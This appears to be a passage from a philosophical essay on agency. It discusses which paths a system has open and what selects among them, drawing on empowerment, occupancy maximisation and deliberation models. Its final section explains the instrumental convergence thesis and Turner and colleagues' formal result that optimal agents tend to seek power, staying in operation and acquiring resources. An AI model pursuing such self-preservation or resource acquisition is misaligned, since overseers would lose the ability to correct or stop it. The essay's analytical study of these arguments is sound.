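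All this may seem to make availability as dependent on the observer as Abel and colleagues say goals are. Some researchers accept that agency depends on a perspective. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They think a system needs parts to do this, so an atom can qualify if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency can't be an objective feature of a system if it depends on the observer's frame. Their objection is a good reason to hope for an account that doesn't depend on the observer, but it doesn't show that such an account exists.

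The best reply is that the system's own causal organisation determines which variables are its actions, whatever the observer prefers. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports an argument of this kind from Barandiaran and colleagues. If every agent needed another agent to distinguish it from its surroundings, the regress would never end, so at least some agents must distinguish themselves. This argument doesn't establish where any particular system's boundary lies, but experiments can help locate it.

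If an experimenter disables the enzyme CheA in *E. coli*, for example, the cell stops tumbling, but the concentration of attractant outside doesn't change. A model that counted that concentration as the cell's action would predict this result incorrectly. The same kind of test would expose the mistake in Tsiokos's control case, in which an outside schedule is mistaken for the system's own choice, because interfering with the system would leave the schedule unchanged. Unlike a marble, the cell also has an internal switch. Its motors turn both ways at different times while its build stays the same, which is evidence that both settings are possible for it.

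This reply is partly convincing, because observers can discover, and be wrong about, which variables a system controls and what values they can take. But several variables usually pass the test. Lehrer's hand depends on his nerves, and his nerves depend on what he chooses, so we still have to say which of these we are varying. A change can also pass the test without being an action, as when the pupil adjusts to the light. Whether a path is available therefore depends on which variable we choose to vary, though the system's organisation limits which choices are reasonable.

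### The safe

Suppose a woman has one attempt at opening a safe whose six-digit code she doesn't know. She can press any six digits, so she can physically enter the right code, whatever it is. But she has no method that guarantees success, because no single entry opens the safe for every possible code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six, because she did. An intentional ability requires some control over the result. The woman has the simple ability to open the safe but not the intentional one. Stit, as we have used it so far, does not capture this difference. The code is already settled when she presses the keys, so if she happens to enter it, the safe opens in every history in that cell and stays shut in the other cells. She therefore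 sees to it that the safe opens, though only by luck.

Her calculated empowerment depends on how we model the code. Suppose she can perceive only whether the door opens. If we put the actual code into the model, her choice of digits can produce either result, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If we instead treat all million codes as equally likely, every entry has the same one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, so the result carries no information about which entry she chose and her empowerment is zero.

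To capture what she can do with the information she has, we have to consider policies as well as single actions. Logicians call a strategy uniform if it gives the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart:

if s ~ s′, then π(s) = π(s′)

Here s ~ s′ means that the agent can't distinguish situation s from situation s′. The woman is in one of a million situations, one for each code, and they all look alike to her. To enter the correct code, she would have to enter a different number in each situation, so that policy isn't uniform and she can't follow it. Under any uniform policy that doesn't involve chance, she enters the same number whatever the code is, and succeeds in one situation out of a million.

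She can still make any of the million entries, including the one that opens the safe, so her ignorance leaves every trajectory possible. But it rules out some policies, meaning rules for choosing among those trajectories. An availability account of bounded systems therefore has to consider which policies a system could follow as well as which trajectories are possible.

If the keypad is behind thick glass, she has a physical limit instead, and couldn't enter the code even if she knew it. An energetic limit restricts how many times she can try. If the lock allows repeated attempts, she can try every code in about 58 days, at five seconds each without a break. If the keys are so stiff that she has strength for only 100 attempts, her chance of opening the safe is one in ten thousand.

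Working through the codes also requires a memory, or at least a written list. The closed safe looks the same after every failure, so if she forgot her earlier attempts and followed a fixed rule with no randomness, she would enter the same number forever. If she instead picked a number at random each time, she would have only about a 63 per cent chance of opening the safe within a million attempts. Information can help much more than extra strength. If the lock clicks at each correct digit and lets her retry the wrong ones, she needs at most ten presses for each digit, or sixty in all.

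Now suppose a note on the safe says that the code is the last six digits of the larger prime factor of a certain 600-digit number, which is the product of two primes of similar length. The note contains all the information she needs, but she could not work out the factors in her lifetime by any known method on an ordinary computer. The condition of uniformity doesn't capture this computational limit. Only one code is consistent with her information, so "enter the correct one" counts as a uniform policy. To exclude that policy, we would have to add that the agent must be able to work out what it tells her to do, using the time and computing power she has.

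In the safe case, the woman has the physical ability but lacks the knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the reverse, a retired ski instructor who may still know how to ski, and can teach it, but can no longer get down the slope. A list of what the instructor knows would overstate what he can do, just as a list of the keys the woman can press overstates what she can bring about.

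### The power to act or not

So far, we have recovered the untaken paths by letting something in the system vary. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Helen Steward (2020) argues that an agent's alternatives must be open in a stricter sense. On her view, to act is to settle something that was unsettled until then. This requires a two-way power, which the agent can exercise or not at a given moment, even if we hold fixed everything that happened before it. Water has only a one-way power to dissolve copper sulphate, because under the right conditions it can't fail to dissolve it.

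Kim Frost raised a dilemma for two-way powers in 2019. Suppose we identify a power by what it is a power to do. If acting and refraining fall under a single description, there is one ordinary power; otherwise there are two, one to act and one to refrain. Either way, a two-way power doesn't seem to be a distinct kind of power. Steward answers that "two-way" describes how events might proceed, not two ways of using the power. Someone uses the power to sing only when she sings, but even when all the conditions for singing are in place, she may sing or not. This answers Frost's dilemma, though it doesn't show that anyone has such a power.

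Radium also seems to meet Steward's condition, if nothing beforehand determines whether an atom emits a particle at a given moment. In an earlier book, Steward accepted that radium might have a two-way power, but she now thinks this was a mistake. Water has the power to dissolve salt right now, because someone need only add salt. Nobody can do anything to make radium emit a particle right now, so she concludes that when radium emits one, it isn't using a power it has at that time. Animals may not do better by this standard. If everything before the moment of action leaves it open whether a spider moves, then nothing done beforehand can guarantee that it moves at that moment either. Steward can say that the spider itself makes the difference, but her critics find that very claim hard to understand.

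In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff objects that accounts based on irreducible two-way powers can't adequately explain how an agent's reasons explain what she does. For example, if the parking driver's wish to leave easily, along with everything else about her, left open whether she would back in, it is unclear how that wish explains why she did. Buckareff also argues that such powers would commit us to substance dualism, the view that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing.

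Steward's view would give an availability account paths that are open regardless of what the observer chooses to leave out. But Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that it also implies that a deterministic world could contain no agents, not even cows or spiders. If physicists showed that our world is deterministic, we would have to conclude on this view that no dog has ever chased a ball. Most people would probably find it more sensible to give up the strict sense of "open", since we recognise the dog as an agent without knowing whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

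### Acting without an alternative

In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Harry Frankfurt described an agent who seems to have no alternative. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and has some way of making him do it, but would rather not interfere. He will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and does it, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done anything else, but he seems fully responsible for what he did. Frankfurt used the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The case also bears on agency, since Jones certainly seems to act.

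We can build a similar case at the fork by adding a gate that closes off Left whenever the creature turns that way, so that it can only end up at R1. The creature never turns Left, and it walks to R1 exactly as it would have without the gate. But the number of ends it can reach has fallen from four to one, and its empowerment over where it ends up has fallen from 2 bits to zero. In the deliberative version of stit, the creature no longer sees to it that it arrives at R1, because every history now leads there. If the walk was the creature's own doing before we added the gate, it is hard to see how an unused gate could change that.

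One reply is that some alternative always remains. The creature could still have turned towards Left, and Jones could at least have begun to decide differently. John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argued that they are too slight to make anyone responsible. But they may be enough for Steward's purposes. If Black had forced Jones to move, the movement arguably would not have been Jones's action, so Jones still had the alternative of not acting.

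David Widerker and others have asked how Black could know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then Jones's decision is determined, and anyone who thinks determined agents don't act won't accept that he acts. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still decide differently after Black has concluded that he need not step in. Mele and David Robb responded in 1998 with a case that needs no sign, in which a process in the agent's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes it himself at that moment. Philosophers still dispute whether their case succeeds.

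Their dispute matters most to people who think that agency and determinism are incompatible. An availability account has a problem even if the two are compatible, because the gate reduces the number of ends without affecting how the creature walks. Kagan and colleagues cite findings that people report a stronger sense of agency when they can compare and choose among alternative actions. But Jones knows nothing about Black, so he would presumably feel just as much in control as if Black weren't there, and we can't tell from that feeling whether his alternatives are real.

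### Ability and opportunity

A defender of an availability account can reply by separating what Jones is able to do from what his situation allows. Hume wrote that liberty, the power to act or not as one wills, belongs to everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains". A chained prisoner can't walk away, but he still knows how to walk, and his legs may be healthy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, he has the general ability to walk but lacks the specific ability, because he has no opportunity to use the general one. The encyclopedia gives the example of a trained tennis player who has the general ability to serve but can't serve now, because she is miles from any court and has no racquet.

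We find the chained prisoner's specific abilities by holding his make-up and surroundings fixed and varying only what he does. To find his general abilities, we also vary his surroundings, for example by removing the chains. Structural availability is closer to specific ability because it takes a system's surroundings into account. By that measure, the prisoner has very few paths open to him, and an account that relied on it alone would imply that he is less of an agent while chained.

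Michael Smith, Vihvelin and Michael Fara have compared abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Similarly, the chains stop the prisoner from using his ability to walk but don't destroy it. A glass that would turn to steel just before anything hit it is also fragile until it changes, even though it would never break. Black would likewise change Jones at the last moment, so on this view Jones keeps the ability to decide differently for as long as Black does nothing.

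Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside a person's control would stop him from exercising an ability, it isn't up to him whether he exercises it. He is right about Jones's situation, but Jones can still have the general ability. An availability account can therefore deal with Frankfurt's case by basing agency on general abilities. The creature at the fork can go either way if nobody installs a gate. But the account then has to say which changes of surroundings count, because almost any system might be able to do almost anything in strange enough surroundings. Even an ability that a person could use only in perfect weather on a perfect court is a general ability, though a very limited one.

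Kagan and colleagues also place agency in a system's capacity to act, unlike the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the word for the exercise of that capacity. They treat behaviour as the way the capacity shows. The best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards, though she would probably have won with different ones. They argue that a brain's capacity for agency is not reduced when the body can't carry out the actions the brain intends. By this standard, the prisoner is no less an agent while chained.

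They propose to test for the capacity by looking at how a system processes information, distinguishing three classes. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states, so its past inputs can affect its response, but it always combines them by the same rule. In a Class III system, the system's earlier activity changes the rule itself. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that every Class III system is an agent.

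This would give a useful test that doesn't depend on what the system happens to do on one occasion, but the classes are not always clear. Kagan and colleagues say that in a Class I system, apart from noise, one could work out the input from the output. They give an ordinary on/off thermostat as an example, but we can't work out a room's temperature just from knowing that the heater is on. They also list a "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, though it too switches between on and off.

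The line between Class II and Class III is even harder to draw. In *E. coli*, the cell's earlier activity changes the methyl groups on its receptors, and these alter how it responds to attractant. If we treat the methyl groups as part of the rule, the rule changes and the bacterium is in Class III. If we treat them as part of the cell's internal state, a single unchanging rule covers the attractant, the methyl groups and the motors, and the bacterium is in Class II. The chemistry is the same either way. Kagan and colleagues could decide by how fast each part changes, since the methyl groups change more slowly than the other reactions, but they would then have to say how slow a change must be to count as a change of rule.

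## What settles which of the open paths is taken?

Even if we agree on which variables the creature at the fork controls, and that all four of its paths are open, we still don't know which path it will take. The strongest objection to availability accounts is that a set of open paths does not explain why a system took a particular one. "It wanted food" is at least an attempt to explain why the creature went Right, though it may be a poor one.

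Two creatures have the same energy and face the same layout of four paths, three of which begin with Left. The first chooses evenly at each junction, so it goes Left half the time. The second chooses evenly among the four whole paths, so it goes Left three quarters of the time. The creatures therefore differ in how they choose, but they have the same reachable set, viability kernel and empowerment, so none of these can explain why the second starves more often.

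*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, which compares ways of motivating artificial agents, similarly distinguishes between an agent's knowledge of what each sequence of actions would lead to and the motivation it uses to evaluate those sequences. Two agents with the same knowledge could still act differently.

A defender of an availability account can reply that the account is only about what makes something an agent. Both creatures may be agents because of the paths open to them, and why one of them went Left is a separate question. This is a fair reply, but it means the selection rule has to explain why the creature went Left, and that rule may turn out to be an objective.

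### Turning probabilities into rewards

We can rewrite a probabilistic selection rule as a set of rewards if we have a second rule to compare it with. Let p be the probabilities with which the creature actually takes each path, and p0 the probabilities under the second rule, called the reference. The reward for a path is

r = log₂ (p / p0)

Here is the result if the creature chooses evenly among whole paths and the reference chooses evenly at each junction:

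| Path | Reference, p0 | Actual, p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three paths through Left | 1/6 | 1/4 | +0.58 |
| The path through Right | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 |

The creature now looks as if it likes the barren ends and dislikes the refuge. But a creature that only wanted as much reward as possible would always go Left, and this one goes Right a quarter of the time. To recover its behaviour, we have to add a cost for departing from the reference. If q is whatever rule the creature might follow, its score is

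score = average of r − average of log₂ (q / p0)

with both averages taken over the paths that q selects. The whole-path rule earns about 0.19 and costs about 0.19, so it scores 0. The junction rule costs nothing but earns about −0.21. Always going Left, and then choosing evenly among the ends, earns 0.58 but costs 1, for a score of about −0.42. No rule scores above 0, and only the whole-path rule reaches it, so the creature does maximise something.

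The control cost is more than a mathematical convenience. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, considers a system that drifts under random noise and compares the probabilities of its paths under two different drifts. The average log ratio of these probabilities equals a control cost, which grows with the square of the push needed to turn one drift into the other. For a given push, the cost is smaller where there is more noise.

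The conversion works only if p0 is positive wherever p is. If the reference never goes to L2 but the creature sometimes does, the reward for that path is infinite. If the reference sometimes goes to L2 but the creature never does, the reward is minus infinity, which amounts to a ban. The rewards are fixed only up to a constant, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change which rule scores best.

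This alone doesn't show that the creature has an objective. We can assign rewards in the same way to a loaded die, or to a marble that rolls left three times out of four. The conversion is a probabilistic counterpart of the utility function that we can construct for any policy. Another weakness is that the rewards depend on the reference. If we make the whole-path rule the reference, without changing either creature, the creature that follows that rule gets a reward of zero for every path and seems to want nothing. The creature that follows the junction rule now gets +1 for the refuge and −0.58 for each barren end, so it seems to want to live.

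The rewards would mean more if the reference came from the system itself. For example, we could use the movement of *E. coli* in water with no gradient as the reference, and compare it with the movement of the same cells in a gradient. The rewards would then measure how the gradient changes where the cells go, though they still wouldn't show that the cells represent anything.

We can also check whether the rewards stay the same when the layout changes. Suppose we add a fourth barren end, L4, with the same reward as the others. A creature with a fixed liking for barren ends, measured against the junction rule, would still go Left three quarters of the time, but one that chooses evenly among whole paths would now go Left four fifths of the time. The logarithm of the number of ways on from the first stop, minus a constant, works as a reward in both layouts. So if this creature has an objective,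 it is probably to have many ways on, and that objective is itself defined by which paths are open.

### A force towards open futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical theory of this kind. They consider all the paths a system might follow from its present state over a fixed span of time, called the horizon, and measure how widely the probability spreads over them. With a sum in place of their integral over continuous paths, the definition is

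S(x) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x)

where x is the present state and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. They then suppose that a force pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest:

F = T × (slope of S at x)

The theory has two free parameters, the horizon and T, which sets the strength of the force. The force vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic.

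Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force:

- **Particle in a box:** The particle moved to the centre, the place farthest from the walls.
- **Cart and pole:** The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. From upright, it takes less energy to swing the pole to any other angle.
- **Tool use:** A disc was too large to enter a tube that held another disc. It knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed the one inside.
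- **Cooperation:** Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string. This pulled an object to where both could reach it.

They found such behaviour only when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough, for example longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. They suggest the force might be the basis of a general model of adaptive behaviour. None of the simulations included a target such as "raise the pole".

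Kappen objects that the formula, as stated, gives no force in the simpler cases. Suppose random kicks jostle a particle with the same average strength everywhere, and we record its position at regular intervals. Each interval adds the same amount of uncertainty about the path, so S is the same from every starting point. Since S has no slope, the force is zero. Kappen argues that the simulations have noise of this kind, and that the walls of the box don't change this because a path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that doesn't. He allows that the argument may fail if some of the moving parts are hidden, which might explain the tool and cooperation simulations, but not those of the particle or the pole.

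His other objection is that S is not well defined in continuous time, because it falls without limit as the interval between records shrinks towards zero. We could replace S with the log ratio between the system's path probabilities and those of a reference, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference. We met the same gap when turning probabilities into rewards.

Kappen's first objection doesn't apply at the fork, because the number of onward paths differs from place to place. If the creature chooses evenly at each junction, its paths from Left have an entropy of 1.58 bits and its paths from Right have zero entropy. A push towards higher entropy therefore sends it Left, where it starves. A longer horizon doesn't help, since a creature at the refuge can only stay there. But we could calculate these entropies only by assuming that the creature chooses evenly. A set of paths has an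 entropy only once each path has a probability, so the theory has to assume a rule for choosing paths before it can provide one.

On another reading, the principle is about our knowledge, and nothing pushes the system. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) takes it to mean that we should be as uncertain as possible about which of the available paths an agent will follow. An observer who considers the creature's four paths equally likely will still expect it to go Left three quarters of the time, without attributing any drive to it. However, ignorance alone doesn't determine whether to treat the paths or the options at each junction as equally likely. An equally ignorant observer who chose the options would expect the creature to go Left half the time.

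### Occupying path space

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to spread themselves over as many future paths as possible. At each step the agent gains

−α ln π(action | state) − β ln p(next state | state, action)

where π is its policy, and α and β are weights. An action earns more the less often the agent takes it in that state, and a result earns more the less likely it was. Later gains count for less, by a factor γ per step, which lies between 0 and 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only smooth measure on which rarer steps earn more and the gains from successive steps add up.

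With α = 1 and β = 0, the values they use in most of their experiments, we can solve the fork by hand. The creature should go Left with probability

3^γ / (3^γ + 1)

If γ is close to 0, the creature ignores the future and goes Left half the time, as under the junction rule. If γ is close to 1, it goes Left nearly three quarters of the time, as under the whole-path rule. So the two rules we started with are the short-sighted and far-sighted limits of a single policy.

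This creature usually starves, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their principle as including a survival instinct. An agent that maximises occupancy avoids death because death leaves it no choices, but our creature has no choices at the refuge either. If it could stay there in two ways, sitting or standing, its probability of going Right would rise from about 27 to 99 per cent with γ at 0.9, even though it would get no more food. The result therefore depends heavily on how the actions are listed, because we could have described sitting and standing as one action.

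In the experiments, survival usually keeps choices open. One agent moved around four rooms with food in a corner of each. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died if it ran out. It used all four rooms, and it visited every location unless each meal supplied very little energy. When its energy was low, it varied its movements little or not at all on its way to food. An agent that maximised food lingered near one source, even though the experimenters had added enough randomness to its choices to make it live about as long as the first agent. An agent that moved at random died before it had explored much of the space.

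In another experiment, a mouse had to get food while a cat chased it. The occupancy-seeking mouse lured the cat around an obstacle and then went for the unguarded food. It led the cat clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse that got a reward for each moment alive went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward for doing so. When it could starve and the only food was far away, it went straight to the food and wandered afterwards.

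Two agents that both favour open futures, in some sense, behaved differently when controlling the same cart and pole. The agent that sought occupancy did many different things, swinging the pole from side to side while keeping it short of the 36 degrees at which the trial ended. The agent that maximised empowerment held the pole close to upright, a state from which it could do many things. Somebody who knew everything about the paths open to the cart could not work out from that alone which of these it would do.

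### Is occupancy an objective?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call occupancy "the goal of behavior", so they don't claim to do without goals. They reject extrinsic rewards, which are fixed scores for taking certain actions in certain states. The rewards they use instead depend on the agent's own policy, so no path at the fork has a fixed value. The path to L2 would give the creature nothing if it always went there, and a lot if it seldom did.

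Occupancy therefore ranks policies, not ends. It differs in this from the driver's wish to face outward, which any of several manoeuvres could satisfy. Still, when an agent adjusts its policy to raise this score, its behaviour has a purpose. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) describes the principle as having "no preferences or epistemic targets", but it too computes a value for each state and derives the policy from it.

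A system can also behave the same way without pursuing occupancy. A creature could carry four cards, one for each path, and draw one at random. At the original fork, we can't tell it from a very far-sighted creature that maximises occupancy. If we add L4 and let both learn the new layout, the maximiser will shift to going Left about four times in five, while the other creature will keep drawing from its four cards. So a system that pursues an objective and one that only follows a rule may take the same paths with the same probabilities until somebody changes the layout.

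Maximizing occupancy favors specific behavior, which depends on the weight β. In one of the 2024 experiments, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet, and the pet's position counted as part of the agent's state. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, since the agent gained only from varying its own actions. With β at 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, because the pet then moved less predictably. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But whether the agent freed its pet depended on β, which the experimenters chose and the layout of the room doesn't determine.

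The path taken also depends on the reference against which an agent is scored. They show that if an agent is scored by how little it departs from a default policy of choosing evenly at each step, its best policy is the default. It then wanders at random, even where that will kill it. At the fork, this policy would give the junction rule. Agents that seek places with more options do so because their score counts the options without first adjusting for their number.

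Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the theory also conceals a requirement to survive. The simulations treat death as a state in which nothing further varies, so it yields no reward. Kiefer points out that physical death breaks down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which increases disorder. An agent that maximised entropy without restriction should therefore tend towards death. He thinks the simulated agent avoids it only because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

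This is most damaging when β is positive, because varied states are then rewarded even if the agent doesn't produce them. When β is 0, only actions count, and a decaying body performs none. The requirement to survive then comes entirely from the list of actions, which includes what a living creature does but not what happens to its remains. That seems reasonable, but we have to decide what the agent is before we can write the list.

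Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare the occupancy principle with active inference, a theory on which agents seek outcomes they prefer or expect while also reducing their uncertainty. Their agents lived on a grid of 25 squares with food sources at two opposite corners, and had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. The occupancy-seeking agents moved between the corners, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the food, while the active-inference agents mostly stayed around one corner. Both kinds of agent had reason to avoid starving, the occupancy-seeking agents because starvation left them with no choices, and the active-inference agents because the researchers had explicitly given them a low preference for having no energy.

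### When inherited goals compete

Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, looks for agency in situations where an organism's goals fail to settle what it does. He starts with an argument against defining agency by goal-directed behaviour. Suppose we write an organism's behaviour as

B = f(Γ)

where Γ stands for everything it senses. He then asks what explains f. If natural selection shaped it, then selection has "pre-decided" how the organism will respond, and the organism no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. Negative feedback is no exception, because an engineer can program it. Goal-directed behaviour may therefore be no more than an evolved function, so we need something else to separate agency from function.

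The argument shows that we can often explain goal-directed behaviour without mentioning agency. But it relies on the idea that an organism's behaviour isn't its own if something else shaped the rule behind it. If chance assembled an exact copy of a gazelle, natural selection wouldn't have shaped the copy's rules, yet the copy would graze and flee just as the original does. It would be odd if only the copy were an agent.

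Desmond also doubts that we can always reduce f to a list of commands. He cites a proof that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves all of them. But a proof of this kind is about finding the best plan, and an organism facing such a problem can still follow a simple rule that any computer could run. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote computed policies for a problem with incomplete information by discounting the future and rounding their agents' beliefs to a grid.

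Desmond's positive account takes deliberation as its model. A judge passing sentence weighs many factors, without a fixed outcome in mind, and then decides. If she follows an ideology or a table of penalties, somebody else has in effect made the decision. He compares deliberation in organisms to symmetry breaking in physics. When a hot magnet cools below a certain temperature, its atoms line up in some direction, though the laws of physics and the initial state favoured none. His example from biology is a gazelle grazing as a lion approaches. The gazelle has inherited tendencies to feed and to flee, and at some distance from the lion the two are in balance. It then runs or goes on grazing, and Desmond holds that the gazelle itself has broken the tie.

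A rock balanced on a ledge also breaks a symmetry when it falls to one side. Desmond replies that Newton's laws already determine how the rock responds to the wind, while natural selection may not have determined what the gazelle does. But Newton's laws apply to the gazelle too. The two cases differ because Desmond considers the rock in terms of Newton's laws and the gazelle in terms of natural selection. He accepts something close to this, since he regards agency as a concept for explaining particular behaviours and not as a line between kinds of things. He also denies that any general rule could separate agents from automata that only seem to deliberate.

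It is hard to tell whether a peahen chooses a mate by following an inherited rule. Peahens respond to at least six visible features of a peacock, including the number, density and colour of his eyespots, and also to the vibration of his feathers. A male with too few eyespots has almost no chance of mating, which suggests an inherited rule. Above that minimum, no single feature that researchers have studied predicts which males succeed. In one study, one peacock mated nine times, and nobody knows why the hens preferred him. Desmond thinks that the hens may be weighing several signals for themselves, though he admits that an inherited mechanism might respond to particular combinations. That possibility seems hard to exclude, because researchers may have failed to find a rule only because it is complicated.

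Desmond applies the same test to *E. coli*. The bacterium swims towards some substances, such as serine, and away from others, such as leucine. When signals conflict it sometimes pauses, which he takes as a sign of balance between goals. How strongly a substance attracts the cells is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow. He leaves open whether the cell deliberates, because nobody has yet shown whether evolution also settled how the cell resolves a conflict. To find out, researchers would have to control conditions around single cells on a scale of micrometres.

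The model does not fully answer the selection problem. Desmond says that some sensory input always breaks the tie, and that a choice without such an input would be noise, not agency. The two creatures that choose at random at the fork would therefore not be deliberating. For a creature that does deliberate, we still need a selection rule that describes how it weighs the inputs. The model also takes the competing goals as given. Desmond denies that deliberation aims at any one of them, but if the gazelle had no tendency to feed or to flee, there would be no tie to break. He has shown how an agent might go beyond its goals, but not how something without goals could be an agent.

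### Guidance from outside

The selection rule might also lie partly outside the system. Babcock and McShea trace goal-directed behaviour to fields, by which they mean larger structures that surround a thing and direct it, such as light or a chemical gradient. Their main example is a dung beetle that must get its ball of dung away before another beetle steals it. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the dung pile.

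Babcock and McShea argue that no purely internal mechanism would work as well. If the beetle followed a built-in series of steps, a single knock could send it the wrong way for good, whereas the light is still there after the knock. The experiment supports this, since beetles with shields had all the internal mechanisms they needed to walk and still got lost.

But the light explains how the beetle keeps to its course better than it explains why the beetle takes that course. The sky looks much the same from either side of the pile, so it can't indicate which way leads away. The beetle can use it like a compass, to hold any direction. *E. coli* is a clearer case, because it swims up a gradient of serine and down a gradient of leucine, and according to Desmond's summary the same type of receptor detects both. Gradients of the same shape can therefore send the cell in opposite directions, so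 the difference must lie in how the cell responds. Babcock and McShea accept that whether a thing follows a field depends on the mechanisms inside it, not on the field alone.

Babcock and McShea use two swimmers to distinguish being directed from being an agent. A rip current carries one away from the shore, although she swims against it. The other leaves the shore on purpose, to get away from noisy children. Babcock and McShea count both movements as goal-directed, because they do not require an inner goal for that. On their view, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, with gravity as the field that directs it. But they count only the second swimmer's movement as her own act, because its main source of direction is an inner goal, her wish for quiet. They describe this wish as a large pattern of activity in her brain that directs the smaller centres controlling her muscles.

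An availability account can adopt part of this without requiring goals. The first swimmer moves out to sea however she swims, while the second could stay near the shore by swimming differently. This suggests that agency requires both that several paths be open and that what happens inside the system affect which one it takes. A system could meet the second condition without selecting a path to achieve a goal.

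Babcock and McShea come close to accepting such a case. They hold that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one because nothing external directs it there, even though it moves aimlessly and will eventually starve. They say an agent can be "maximally agential" while moving at random. They still hold that every agent is goal-directed, since structures within the bacterium direct its parts, but the bacterium as a whole need not be moving toward anything.

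Their own account of control makes this example doubtful, though. They say one thing controls another only if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. Someone who throws dice causes the result but doesn't control it, so she isn't an agent with respect to the numbers. The bacterium can control how often it tumbles, but each tumble points it in a random direction, so without a gradient it has no more control over where it ends up than the thrower has over the dice.

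## How much behaviour can be predicted from the options alone?

The paths open to the creature don't determine which one it takes, but they can make some choices more likely than others. Suppose the creature will go to whichever end it values most, but we know nothing about what it values. We can model this by drawing a number for each of L1, L2, L3 and R1, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each end is equally likely to get the highest number, so the creature goes Left with probability three quarters. This holds whether the numbers follow a bell curve or are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prediction assumes that the creature has an objective, but we don't need to know which one.

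This calculation treats each end as a prize that the creature collects once. Suppose instead that it collects the number at every step while it lasts, and nothing after it starves. It then collects once at a barren end but N times at the refuge. If the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, Left is better with probability

3 / (4N)

because the highest of the three barren ends averages 3/4, and R1's number has to be less than 1/N of that highest number. If N is 1, we get three quarters again. If N is 2, the probability falls to 37.5 per cent, and if N is 10, to 7.5 per cent. So even one extra payment at the refuge makes the creature more likely to go Right.

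The reversal also depends on the rewards being positive. If they lie between −1 and 0, every step is unpleasant, and starving early ends the unpleasantness. Left is then better in seven eighths of the draws when N is 2. The fork has the same layout in all these cases, but the predictions differ because we assume different things about how rewards add up and what starvation is worth.

### Power and "most" reward functions

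People who study the risks of advanced AI often rely on a looser argument of this kind, the instrumental convergence thesis. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some things help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

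They work with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, possibly with some chance involved. Here, rewards depend only on the state. An optimal policy collects the most reward in total, with later rewards again counting for less by a factor γ per step. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define it as

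POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function and V(s) is the most reward an agent with that function can collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In this model, an agent in a final state receives that state's reward forever, so even a starved creature keeps collecting reward. If the rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the creature has a power of 0.75 at Left and 0.5 at Right.

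Unlike empowerment, which is defined without goals, this measure averages over many goals, so its value depends on which ones we consider likely. If we were sure that the creature valued only R1, it would have more power at Right than at Left.

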